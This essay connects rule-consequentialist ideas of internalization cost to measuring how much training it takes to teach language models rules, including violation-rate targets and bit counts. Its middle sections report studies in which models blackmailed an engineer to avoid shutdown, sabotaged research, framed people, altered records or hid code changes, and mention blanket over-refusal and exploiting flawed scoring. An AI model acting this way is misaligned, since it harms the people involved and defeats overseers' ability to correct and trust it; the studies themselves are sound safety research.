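# Measuring the Cost of Internalizing Rules in Language Models

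## What does rule consequentialism count as the cost of internalizing a rule?

Rule consequentialism is a theory about what makes an act wrong. Its supporters judge rules by their consequences and then judge acts by those rules. Act consequentialists judge each act directly, and usually hold that an act is wrong whenever another available act would have brought about more good. Suppose a doctor could do slightly more good overall by breaking a promise to a patient. An act consequentialist would say she ought to break it. A rule consequentialist looks for the set of rules that would be best for people in general to hold, finds that it includes a rule against breaking promises for small gains, and concludes that breaking the promise would be wrong. Rule consequentialism goes back at least to George Berkeley in 1712, according to the philosopher Brad Hooker's entry *Rule Consequentialism* (2003)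 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Much of the recent debate has been about Hooker's own version of the theory.

Rule consequentialists like Hooker assess a *rule code*, a whole set of moral rules taken together, partly by its *internalization cost*, which is everything of value that people give up to get the code internalized. To internalize a code is, roughly, to make it part of one's conscience. This takes effort from both teachers and learners, and the learning may be unpleasant.

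Philosophers have mostly had to guess how much it costs human learners to internalize a rule code. This cost may be measurable for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them to follow rules and can log every step of the training. Whether it is measurable depends on what the philosophers wanted to count.

### Hooker's formulation

Hooker defines rule consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), and Driver (2002) quotes the definition in full in her review of the book. Under this definition, an act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by the code "whose internalization by the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" has the highest expected value in terms of well-being, with some priority for the worst off. Hooker adds that the calculation "includes all costs of getting the code internalized".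 If two codes tie for best, the one closer to conventional morality applies.

Nearly every phrase in this formulation affects what a measure of cost would have to do, including the word "internalization". Earlier rule consequentialists compared codes by the results of people's complying with them. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker argues that this is too narrow. He imagines that the only way to get everyone to follow the rule "maximize the good, impartially considered" on every occasion is to bring people up to care equally about everyone, which they can manage only by caring weakly about everyone. They would all comply, but they would be mostly apathetic. Counting only the effects of their acts would miss the apathy, so Hooker also counts the effects of having internalized the rules.

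Hooker puts the "overwhelming majority" at about 90 per cent. The remaining people don't internalize the code, which gives those who do a reason to have rules about punishment. "Everyone everywhere" means one code for all societies. Hooker and Fletcher (2008) explain in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* that it also means the same share of each socio-economic group within a society, so the cost of a rule about helping others includes the cost of teaching it to the poor.

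A code's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the evidence. Hooker prefers expected value to actual value because it is unfair to blame people for not following rules whose benefits they could not have foreseen. This makes the cost easier to measure, since the theory requires only a well-grounded estimate rather than the true figure.

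Giving priority to the worst off makes the cost harder to calculate. Hooker illustrates this priority with two codes for a society of 10,000 worse-off and 100,000 better-off people. Under the first code, each worse-off person has 1 unit of well-being and each better-off person has 10. Under the second, they have 8 and 9. The first code produces more total well-being, 1,010,000 units to 980,000, but if the well-being of the worse-off group counts double, the second code comes out ahead, 1,060,000 to 1,020,000. With the same weighting, a burden of moral education counts for more when it falls on people who have little. Hooker regards it as unsettled whether the theory should include this priority.

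### What goes into the cost

No single passage in these texts lists every cost. The most obvious is teaching. Hooker mentions the time, energy and attention needed to make children altruistic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts costs to both teachers and learners, including a cognitive cost for each rule learned. Hooker and Fletcher describe the costs of a rule about beneficence as "time, effort and psychological turmoil". They add that these costs grow as rules become more complex and demanding, and that they recur with each generation because infants always start out about as selfish as the generation before.

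Richard Brandt, an earlier rule utilitarian whom Hooker follows on several points, gave a different list. In a passage quoted in Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt names restrictions on individual freedom, pangs of guilt, and the effort of moral education as costs of a moral system.

Guilt is an odd sort of cost because people don't feel it when it succeeds in deterring them. In *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) model a person who can commit an act that brings them a benefit *u* and does others a harm *h*. Society can, at a cost, raise people to feel guilt *g* if they commit the act, and they refrain when *g* is greater than *u*. If society could fit guilt exactly to each situation, it would instil guilt only where it was strong enough to deter, so nobody would ever feel any and the upbringing would be the only cost. But real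 moral rules cover broad classes of acts, such as all lies, so one level of guilt has to serve for very different lies. Some people lie anyway and feel guilty, occasionally over a lie that did more good than harm, while others refrain from lies that would have been useful. The amount of guilt a code produces therefore depends on how coarse its rules are and how often people break them.

The strain of resisting temptation is part of the turmoil, like guilt. The gain that the tempted person passes up is counted separately, because forgoing it is a result of following the rule.

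Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, counts the costs of maintaining a code as well as those of teaching it. Brandt did the same, according to the review article *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt* (1993). Because people forget or drift, a society has to keep reinforcing its code. The final kind of cost is a lasting change in what people are like, such as the apathy in Hooker's example, which would persist even if the teaching were quick and painless.

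### Why only new generations

Hooker counts the cost of getting "each new generation" to internalize a code, which leaves out the large cost of changing the minds of people already raised with conflicting beliefs. Suppose a code requires religious toleration, but the existing population was brought up to believe that the members of one religion are superior and should get the best jobs. Persuading these people to give up their belief would cost far more than teaching toleration to children who had never learned otherwise. Hooker accepts that the persuasion may be well worth the trouble, but he denies that its cost should count against the tolerant code.

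Hooker excludes the cost of converting people from their existing moral beliefs for two reasons. First, if conversion costs counted, an unjustified belief would affect which code is best merely because people already held it. A non-sexist code, for example, would rank lower because of the effort needed to dislodge sexism. Second, the verdict would vary from place to place. It costs more to reach a non-racist code from a racist one than from one that is already non-racist, so the best code for Michigan in the 1960s might differ from the best code for Mississippi. Hooker wants the same code for both. He therefore imagines teaching each code to children who have not yet learned any moral code, though they do have natural inclinations, chiefly a strong partiality towards themselves and a few others.

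Other philosophers disagree, and the encyclopedia entry names several who argue that the theory should allow for differences between societies. According to *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt*, Brandt counts the costs of establishing a code starting from a society's current state. Hooker himself lists a further objection to his view as unresolved. If the people who teach the first generation grew up with a different code, they will feel the conflict between the two. That looks like a cost of getting the new code internalized, even though the pupils start without a code.

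Hooker specifies the kind of learner as well as the starting point: he counts the cost for human beings with roughly their present nature. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* he sets aside any generation that comes after a development that greatly lowers the cost of internalizing complex or demanding codes. He and Fletcher give genetic engineering as an example.

### How the cost can change which code wins

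The encyclopedia entry shows the effect with two invented codes. Code A is simple and undemanding, and its expected value once people have accepted it is *n*. Code B is more complicated and demanding, and its expected value once accepted is *n* + 5. Before counting the cost of internalization, B is better. If internalizing Code A costs 1 unit and internalizing Code B costs 7, the net values are *n* − 1 for A and *n* − 2 for B, so A is better. In general, the more ambitious code is better only if its extra benefit is larger than its extra cost, and here B's extra benefit of 5 is smaller than its extra cost of 6.

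Hooker uses the same reasoning to limit how much a moral code can require people to do for strangers. Children begin by caring mostly about themselves and a few others, so each further step towards impartiality costs more to instil. Past some point, the added cost exceeds the good the extra aid would do.

That argument depends on the size of the cost, and Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, doubts that the cost is as large as Hooker needs. Novice Buddhists learn an impersonal ethics based on the belief that there is no enduring self, and societies have brought people to accept human sacrifice and suicide attacks as obligations. Sauchelli argues that it is unclear whether any of this took great effort beyond starting early. The examples show that people can internalize very demanding codes, but they don't show how large the cost was for those people or how many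 of those taught ended up living by the code.

Neither side has figures for these costs, and the 1 and the 7 in the example are made up. Hooker and Fletcher concede that comparing codes involves a great deal of "guesswork". Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that their assumptions about the cost of instilling guilt do not rest on firm knowledge of how moral emotions work.

### Internalization cost and compliance effects

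*Compliance effects* are the good and bad results of people following a rule. If a rule requires the well-off to give a tenth of their income to the poor, the money donors lose and the meals recipients gain are compliance effects. The years parents spend patiently teaching the rule, their children's resentment, and the guilt of those who give less than they should are internalization costs. The code's total includes each compliance effect and each internalization cost once.

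The donors' sacrifice is already in the total as a compliance effect, so subtracting it again as a rough indicator of internalization cost would count it twice. This mistake is easy to make, since a demanding rule is costly to teach largely because it is costly to follow. The internalization cost adds only what it takes to make people willing to bear the sacrifice.

Kaplow and Shavell's measure of social welfare separates the effects of conduct from the effects of instilling a morality. Two of its four parts cover conduct, namely what people gain from their acts and what those acts do to others. The other two are the guilt and virtue that people feel and the cost of the upbringing, which exist only because society set out to instil a morality. The feelings can make a positive contribution, since feeling virtuous is pleasant. Other welcome effects of holding a code also count in its favour.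 For example, people may feel safer simply from knowing which rules their neighbours accept.

A harder case is conduct that the rule does not require. Suppose that children who learn a strict rule against lying also become tactless and volunteer hurtful truths. The rule only forbids lies, so the hurt is not an effect of compliance. It results from how the children internalized the rule, and since Hooker counts every effect of internalization, it is an internalization cost.

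### What a measure would have to do

Four requirements on any proposed measure of internalization cost follow from all this.

1. It covers all costs, to anyone. A record of teachers' hours leaves out the learners' turmoil, the upkeep, and any harm to bystanders from side effects such as tactlessness. A partial measure can still be useful, provided that whoever uses it knows what is missing.

2. It converts into well-being. Suppose researchers established only that Code B costs seven times as much to internalize as Code A. If the costs are 1 and 7 units of well-being, A wins, as before. If they are 0.5 and 3.5, then B wins, by *n* + 1.5 to *n* − 0.5. The ratio is the same in both cases, so the ratio cannot settle which code is better. The theory subtracts costs from benefits, and that takes a common unit.

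3. It refers to a stated end state and a stated starting point. Smith points out that teachers can affect how many people accept a code through their choice of method, and that a harsher method may win more acceptance at a higher price. For many codes, she argues, total welfare rises with acceptance up to some level and then falls, as the burden of teaching and maintaining the more demanding provisions outgrows the gain. In her illustration one code does best at about 75 per cent acceptance and another at about 80, and the ranking of the two at full acceptance is the reverse of their ranking at their best points. "The cost of Code B" therefore has no definite size until somebody says how much acceptance the teaching is to achieve. The starting point matters for the reason that Hooker gave: the same code costs more to teach to people who must first unlearn another one.

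4. It applies to whole codes. Hooker's definition ranks codes, and rules within a code affect one another. A rule about punishment is worth teaching only if some people will break the other rules, and learners have to find out what to do when two rules conflict. One could measure rules singly and add up the results if their costs were independent, but nothing in the definition guarantees that they are.

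Some rule consequentialists would reverse the third requirement. Tim Mulgan asks which moral outlook it would be best to teach the next generation, without fixing the degree of acceptance in advance. A measure suited to his view would hold the teaching fixed and report how much of the code the learners internalized.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It produces sentences by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has billions of them.

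Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous requests.

Developers give a model such habits in later training stages, called post-training. In fine-tuning, the model trains on a smaller, more selective set of examples, often conversations whose answers show the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring procedure rates them. The scores may come from people, from a second model trained to predict people's ratings, or from a model that checks each answer against written rules. The algorithm then adjusts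 the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The *recipe* is the training method together with its data source, settings and order of stages.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights during training. The *starting model* is the checkpoint from which training on a rule begins. Developers can train one copy of a checkpoint on Code A and another on Code B, so both codes are taught to identical learners, which is impossible with children. The starting model may come straight from pretraining or may already have gone through post-training. A post-trained model may have habits that the new training has to undo, and the cost of internalizing the rule will then include something like the conversion costs that Hooker left out. Even a freshly pretrained model is at best loosely comparable to a child who has not yet learned a moral code, because it has trained on a vast amount of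 human moral argument.

The rules often come from a document in which the developer describes how its model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. *Model spec* is also the general term for such documents. A model spec is the closest thing in the field to a rule code, because it combines many rules with exceptions and guidance on which consideration should prevail when two conflict. Developers turn it into training material, for example by having people or other models write and grade answers according to it.

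## When has a language model internalized a rule?

As with teaching people a code of conduct, the resources needed to teach a model a rule depend on how well the model has to follow it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines the *alignment burden* as the amount of a given resource, such as training examples or computation, that a given training method needs to bring a model from a given starting point to a safety target. The target consists of an evaluation, which is a set of test cases, and a maximum *violation rate*, the share of test cases in which the model breaks the rule.

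A model can meet a safety target without having internalized any rule, either because the test prompts contain the rule or because the model trained on nearly identical cases. To choose a better target, we need to know what internalization is.

### Two accounts of internalization

On Hooker's account, as Smith summarizes it, a person has internalized a code when she is disposed to comply with it, to think well of others who comply, to feel guilt or shame when she breaks it, and to resent other people's violations. She also believes that these dispositions are justified. She may still break the code by misapplying it or giving in to temptation. A person can also comply with a code without having internalized it, like a shoplifter who refrains from stealing only while a guard is watching.

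Paulson (2024), in *Internalizing rules*, complains that such lists give diagnostic criteria without explaining why those criteria belong together. His own account, drawn from developmental psychology, is that internalization shifts the burden of instruction from the teacher to the student. Two- and three-year-olds often repeat an adult's instructions aloud while doing something else. By four or five they also act on what they repeat, because they can now play the instructor's part as well as their own. Later they give themselves the instructions silently, and with enough practice they stop needing them. Internalization is complete when the learner recognizes a situation and responds as the rule requires, without instruction from anyone, including herself. Paulson, for example, has only partly internalized the rules of musical notation. He can read music but can't sight-read, and he often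 has to remind himself which line of the treble clef stands for which note.

This account also explains the guilt. A treasurer tempted to embezzle from a charity imagines a moral teacher's lecture and experiences the teacher's indignation as guilt. If Paulson is right, humans feel guilt because they learn moral rules from other people who get upset when someone breaks them. A language model learns differently, so a lack of guilt would not by itself show that it had failed to internalize a rule.

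Researchers can test some of the outward dispositions on Hooker's list, such as whether a model criticizes others for violating a rule. No test of conduct can settle whether the model feels anything. Paulson's criterion is easier to apply to a model than to a child, because researchers control which instructions the model receives. They can check whether the model follows a rule stated in its prompt, then whether it still follows the rule when the prompt omits it, in unfamiliar situations, and after further training.

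### With the rule in the prompt

The prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. Developers often give a model standing instructions without training it, by putting them in a part of the prompt called the system prompt. How well this works varies between models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that in experiments where the system prompt contained a regulation, some models treated it as binding almost regardless of how the user framed the request. Others complied well when the regulation was an explicit command with prominent penalties, and less well when the wording was softer or another goal competed with the regulation.

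In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improve compliance by having the model check its own answers. The model receives a list of principles, drafts an answer, and rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it writes a critique and a revision. The researchers deliberately chose principles that developers had not trained the models to follow, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context.

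When a code of twelve such principles was only listed in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini violated the average principle in 7.7 per cent of its answers, compared with 3.45 per cent under the full procedure. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the rate fell from 47.3 to 13.3 per cent. A larger model scored the answers. It agreed with human raters about whether an answer violated a principle 81 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (80 per cent).

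This method uses extra tokens on every answer, and the number does not fall with repetition. In rule-consequentialist terms, all the extra computation goes to maintaining the rules rather than teaching them. GPT-4.1-mini used 742 tokens per answer with the list alone and 3,717 with Reflect, a difference of nearly 3 billion tokens over a million answers. A more exhaustive procedure of repeated critique cut violations to 1.4 per cent but used 20,744 tokens per answer.

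When Bell and colleagues removed the principles from the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 1.68 out of 5 for conformity to them. By Paulson's standard, the model had not internalized the principles, because it relied on having them in the prompt.

### Without the rule in the prompt

Training can remove the need for the reminder. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 of the revised answers, and its score without the principles in the prompt rose from 1.68 to 4.60. They also trained the model to prefer each revised answer to the original draft, using 1,364 pairs from the same procedure, but with the settings they used, this raised the score only to 1.70.

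*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a more general way to train the effect of a system prompt into the weights. A student model without the prompt learns to answer as a teacher model with the prompt would. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) tests models without rules in the prompt. It uses a bare prompt that tells the model only to be a helpful assistant and respond to the request, to observe its "baseline internalized" behaviour instead of its obedience to prompted rules.

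A model that behaves well without its instructions can do worse when they are restored. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained students by this kind of distillation in 14 combinations of models and tasks, then put the original instructions back in the prompt. In 8 of the 14, the students became less accurate, and they often got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the instructions. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that has internalized its instructions should behave the same with or without them, which they call *context invariance*. In some other combinations the instructions still helped, which they interpret as incomplete internalization. Paulson would presumably agree, since those students still needed instruction.

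The tasks were medical questions, puzzles, mathematics and classifying harmful content, so the result may not carry over to moral rules. But running an evaluation both with and without the rule in the prompt takes little extra work, and a deployed model may well be given a prompt that restates a rule it has already learned.

Similarly, Bell and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than the ordinary model when they went back through the full Reflect procedure. They suggest that the models may have learned to name the principles and imitate the form of a good answer, which made bad answers harder to catch. If so, the score of 4.60 may overstate what the model had learned.

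### In unfamiliar situations

A rule against blackmail is of limited use if the model follows it only in scenarios like those it trained on. Anthropic had found that, in fictional scenarios, its models and other developers' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. They tested models on three kinds of "honeypots", scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach a goal: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them.

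The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which it declined similar honeypots. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to be transparent and respect established norms, and deleted those instructions before training. These answers more often gave ethical reasons for declining. Training on the best set of them reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and increasing the data to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 per cent.

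Training on a different dataset produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens. In the dataset's conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model never has to decide whether to give in to temptation itself.

The recipes differed even more on Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for a broader range of misbehaviour and does not resemble the honeypots. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that training on honeypots did not improve the results. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the experimental models. A developer would therefore count 85 million tokens of honeypot training as a success if the target covered only honeypots, but probably as a failure if it included the broader assessment. The training might also do harm by removing the symptom that would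 have alerted the developer to a wider problem.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This material was not aimed at the blackmail scenarios, but training on a large set of it reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. (Model spec midtraining, another method from Anthropic, similarly teaches a model the contents of its spec before further alignment training.) Recall alone would not show that a model acts on the constitution, but models that recalled more of it also tended to do better on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test. The researchers therefore concluded that the models had "somewhat" internalized the content.

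On the dispositional account, however, one of their results suggests that internalization was incomplete. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model. Similarly, someone who can report what her church teaches but gives other answers when asked for her own view has not fully internalized its teaching.

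These comparisons are limited because Anthropic ran them on its own models and because the advice data differed from the honeypot data in several ways at once. The reasons in the answers may therefore not explain the whole improvement. The figure of 3 million tokens also excludes the work of producing the data. Claude drafted each prompt, revised it, wrote an answer and then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution. Without the final rewrite, misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

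Even a broad assessment covers a finite set of failures. A follow-up study on Anthropic's blog searched simulated deployments more widely and found agents altering records and hiding a code change, among other things. Canale distinguishes *observed alignment*, which the evaluation in use reports, from *audited alignment*, which an additional audit reveals, and *true alignment*, which nobody observes directly because even an audit can miss failures. Developers can only check targets for observed or audited alignment.

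### After further training

Developers often continue training a model after it has learned a rule, and the later training may weaken what it learned. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. They gave one only generic fine-tuning. They first trained the other three on the constitution documents, then trained one on the same generic data, one on examples of harmless behaviour, and one on answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments chosen to reduce harmful behaviour. The versions that began better aligned stayed better aligned throughout.

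This test was fairly gentle because the later training pushed in the same direction as the documents. Training that rewarded breaking the rule would be a harder test. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its scoring if its training environments encourage that.

Evaluators should test the version of the model that people will use, after all its training. Requiring the model to keep a rule through any further training would be too strict, since a person can have internalized honesty even if some possible later experience would corrupt her. If training after the model learned the rule has weakened it, the cost of restoring it counts as upkeep.

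For a model, then, the closest match to internalization is following the rule when the prompt doesn't state it and the situation is unfamiliar. Paulson's account supports both conditions. The learner no longer needs instruction, and the rule has changed how she classifies situations, which should help her with cases nobody has taught her.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Hooker and Fletcher present Hooker's figure of 90 per cent as a compromise between having a code for everyone and one that deals with people who reject it.

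Michael Ridge objects that the 90 per cent figure is arbitrary. Under his alternative, *variable-rate* rule utilitarianism, the best code has the highest average expected value across all levels of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher reply that a single unusual level can then decide the result. In their example, Code A is worth 100 at every level, while Code B is worth −10 at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent acceptance but 323 at 100 per cent. Code B averages 101, so it ranks higher even if universal acceptance is impossible. Smith proposes judging each code at the level of acceptance that produces the most good, and calls this *optimum-rate* rule utilitarianism.

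Thousands of copies of a model can run at once with the same weights, so it cannot be that 90 per cent of them have internalized a code and the rest have not. But Smith points out that a level of acceptance can mean a share of agents or a share of occasions. The agents could be all the different models in use, which is the closest parallel to Hooker's society, but each developer controls only its own models. For one model, the level has to mean a share of occasions, which could be different situations or repeated runs of the same one.

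A useful report gives a model's rate of rule violations in individual situations as well as the average, because the same average can describe different patterns of behaviour. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of tests spread evenly over 1,000 situations. It might break the rule every time in 100 of them and never in the other 900. Anyone who discovered one of the 100 could then produce the violation at will, from every copy of the model. Or the model might break the rule in one run out of ten in every situation. A user couldn't then count on a violation at the first attempt, but would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one in ten attempts at any situation.

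Hooker's argument doesn't justify a 10 per cent violation rate for a model. His 90 per cent is the share of people who accept the code, not the share of acts that comply with it. His reason for assuming less than full acceptance is that a code needs rules about people who reject it, which is irrelevant to how often one model may commit blackmail.

Smith's approach is more helpful here. A developer would keep lowering the violation rate until a further reduction wasn't worth the extra tokens. Finding that point requires knowing how many tokens it takes to reach several different rates. In the honeypot experiments with reasons included, about 30 million tokens reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 3 per cent, and reaching 1 per cent took about 55 million more. Averaging the token counts over all rates, as Ridge does, would bring back the problem that Hooker and Fletcher identified, because the tokens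 needed to eliminate the last few violations could dominate the average.

Smith also objects that, in every version of the theory, the results of 60 per cent acceptance depend on what the other 40 per cent do instead. In one of her examples, she compares two codes, each accepted by one person and rejected by another. The second code is better, by 175 to 160, if the rejecter acts from self-interest, but the first is better, by 80 to 70, if the rejecter follows the prevailing morality. Smith sees no reliable way to know what rejecters would do. With a model, researchers can at least read the failed test cases. They may find that one model's violations are mostly tactless remarks and another's are mostly threats, a difference that a single violation rate would hide.

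### A definition of the target

It is easy to get a low violation rate by making the model useless. A model that refuses every request will never help with a crime or tell a lie. Refusing everything breaks a code that includes a duty to help people, but it can still meet a target for a single prohibition. Such a target therefore needs explicit limits on *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that the rule was not meant to cover, and on *capability regression*, the loss of general ability caused by training on the rule.

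A *target*, then, is a stated evaluation and the highest violation rate tolerated on it, together with any limits on side effects. For it to represent internalization, the evaluation should leave the rule out of the prompt and include situations unlike the training data. It should test the version of the model that people will use. For a rule against blackmail, a developer might require all of the following, with figures invented for illustration:

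- The model commits blackmail in at most 0.1 per cent of runs across a varied set of unfamiliar scenarios, and in at most 1 per cent of runs of any one scenario.
- Restating the rule in the prompt does not raise either rate above its limit.
- The model refuses at most 1 per cent more harmless requests than the starting model did.
- Its score on a stated test of general ability falls by at most one percentage point.

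A target for a whole code of rules would need limits for each rule, stricter limits for grave violations, and test cases in which the rules conflict. The developer would also need to be able to run enough tests to confirm rates this low.

A complete target alone does not determine a cost. Timothy Miller, whose argument Paulson discusses, notes that different ways of teaching can produce the same internalized state at different costs, and the honeypot experiments support this. Any figure for the cost of a rule therefore has to be reported with both the target and the teaching method.

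## Can the cost of a rule be counted in bits?

The honeypot experiments gave very different token counts for the same rule because the researchers used different teaching methods. A figure that depended only on the rule, the target and the starting model would be more useful. One candidate is the least information, measured in bits, that must be added to the starting model by any method to make it meet the target. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers, and ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities.

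### What a model has to be told

Counts of this kind go back to the principle of *minimum description length*, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It favours the model that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning with a story about two people. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a starting model and have agreed on a training algorithm. Alice has a list of questions with their correct answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice wants Bob to end up with the trained model, but sending him billions of weights would be wasteful, so she sends him the answers one at a time in a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability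 of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical, and later answers usually take fewer bits.

Some of Alice's bits may teach the model nothing. If the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions come from coin flips, she sends about 1,000 bits and the model is no better at predicting the next flip. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the bits that the final model would still need for the same number of new answers:

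*excess description length* = bits sent for *n* answers − *n* × (bits per new answer with the final model)

For the coin flips, the excess is about zero. If the answers follow a rule that the model learns after 20 examples, Alice sends about 20 bits for those examples and almost nothing for the other 980, so the excess is about 20 bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that, on a graph of the model's errors during training, the excess is the area between the falling curve and its final level.

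The method works on real networks. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used this kind of code to compress the labels of a standard collection of handwritten digits to about 4,100 bits, 2.1 per cent of their uncompressed length, without encoding any weights. But this total is specific to one training run, and a different algorithm or a different order of examples would change it.

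### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, remove this dependence by taking the minimum over all methods. They define a task *T* by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, the probability of each input, and a scoring function *S* that rates an output given its input. In school mathematics, for example, the inputs are word problems and the rating is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program *P* is its average rating, with each input *x* weighted by its probability:

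score(*P*) = average of *S*(*x*, *P*(*x*))

*Task complexity* at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target:

C(*T*, δ) = smallest length of *P* such that score(*P*) ≥ δ

A self-contained program that solved 90 per cent of the problems would presumably be enormous, because it would have to include everything needed to understand English. The conditional version of the definition gives the program free use of a model's weights, θ:

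C(*T*, δ | θ) = smallest length of *P* such that score(*P* using θ) ≥ δ

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call the difference between the two quantities the information that the model contains about the task. The conditional version is the relevant one for the cost of a rule because it counts only what someone has to add to the starting model.

No general method can compute the exact length of the shortest program that reaches the target. To show that a 4,000-bit program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones will. But the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper bound on the length of the shortest.

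Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways:

- A prompt program contains a compressed text, such as a few worked examples, and puts it in front of each question.
- A data program contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- A parameter program contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researchers trained beforehand, and attaches it to the model.

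They compressed text using the model's own predictions, as Alice does, and usually counted 16 bits for each adapter weight. They also counted the script that runs everything, but treated the Python language and its libraries as free. Counting in bits makes it possible to compare 1,000 examples with a million weights, which earlier researchers couldn't do because they counted examples, weights or prompts separately.

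### How many bits the experiments took

The researchers used three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and two versions of Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. On the mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 characters of uncompressed text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. A program of roughly 1.2 million bits, the size of a small image file, raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

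In translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The third task was to obey explicit instructions, such as writing only in lower case or using no commas, and all three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores on it. In general, prompts were the shortest programs and gave modest gains, data programs were longer, and adapters were the longest.

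The pretrained 7-billion-weight Olmo3 could reach 67.6 per cent in mathematics, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored little better than programs of that length. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and that post-training lets very short programs reach it. They acknowledge that the developers had included training data for both the mathematics and the instruction task in post-training, which could explain part of the drop in program length.

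The pretrained SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits to reach its best mathematics score, about as many as it takes to write out all its weights at 16 bits each. This bound is probably very loose, because the mathematics training set takes up only about 30 million bits, and a program containing it could in principle repeat the training and arrive at the same weights.

### A moral rule in bits

The definition can also apply to a moral rule, though none of these tasks is one. The inputs are situations, the outputs are what the model says or does in them, and the model is the starting checkpoint. The score is the rate of compliance, so a target score of 99 per cent means a violation rate of at most 1 per cent.

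As with any target, the scoring has to limit over-refusal and capability regression. Otherwise, a one-line program that refuses every request would reach the target score, and the rule would appear to require very few bits.

Suppose a developer wants a model with 8 billion weights to obey this rule: "Do not threaten to reveal private information about anyone in order to influence what they do." *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts English at about 1 bit per character, or 10 bits per word with a restricted vocabulary. The rule has 94 characters and 16 words, so it takes between 94 and 160 bits. The prompting scripts of Vergara-Browne and colleagues took 3,704 bits, so a program containing both the script and the rule takes about 3,800 bits.

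The developer could train an adapter instead. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA, the most widely used kind, has at least 3 million weights on Llama 3 8B, even at its smallest setting. At 16 bits each, that is 48 million bits. Suppose the prompt achieves 95 per cent compliance and the adapter 99.5 per cent. The complexity of the rule is then at most 3,800 bits for a target of 95 per cent and at most 48 million bits for a target of 99 per cent. If somebody finds a 2,000-character prompt that reaches 99 per cent, the bound for 99 per cent falls to under 6,000 bits.

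A smaller adapter might also lower the bit count. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports making a model's answers shorter by training only the 4,096 numbers that represent one invented word, which take up about 65,500 bits. Nobody knows whether a moral rule would fit in that few bits.

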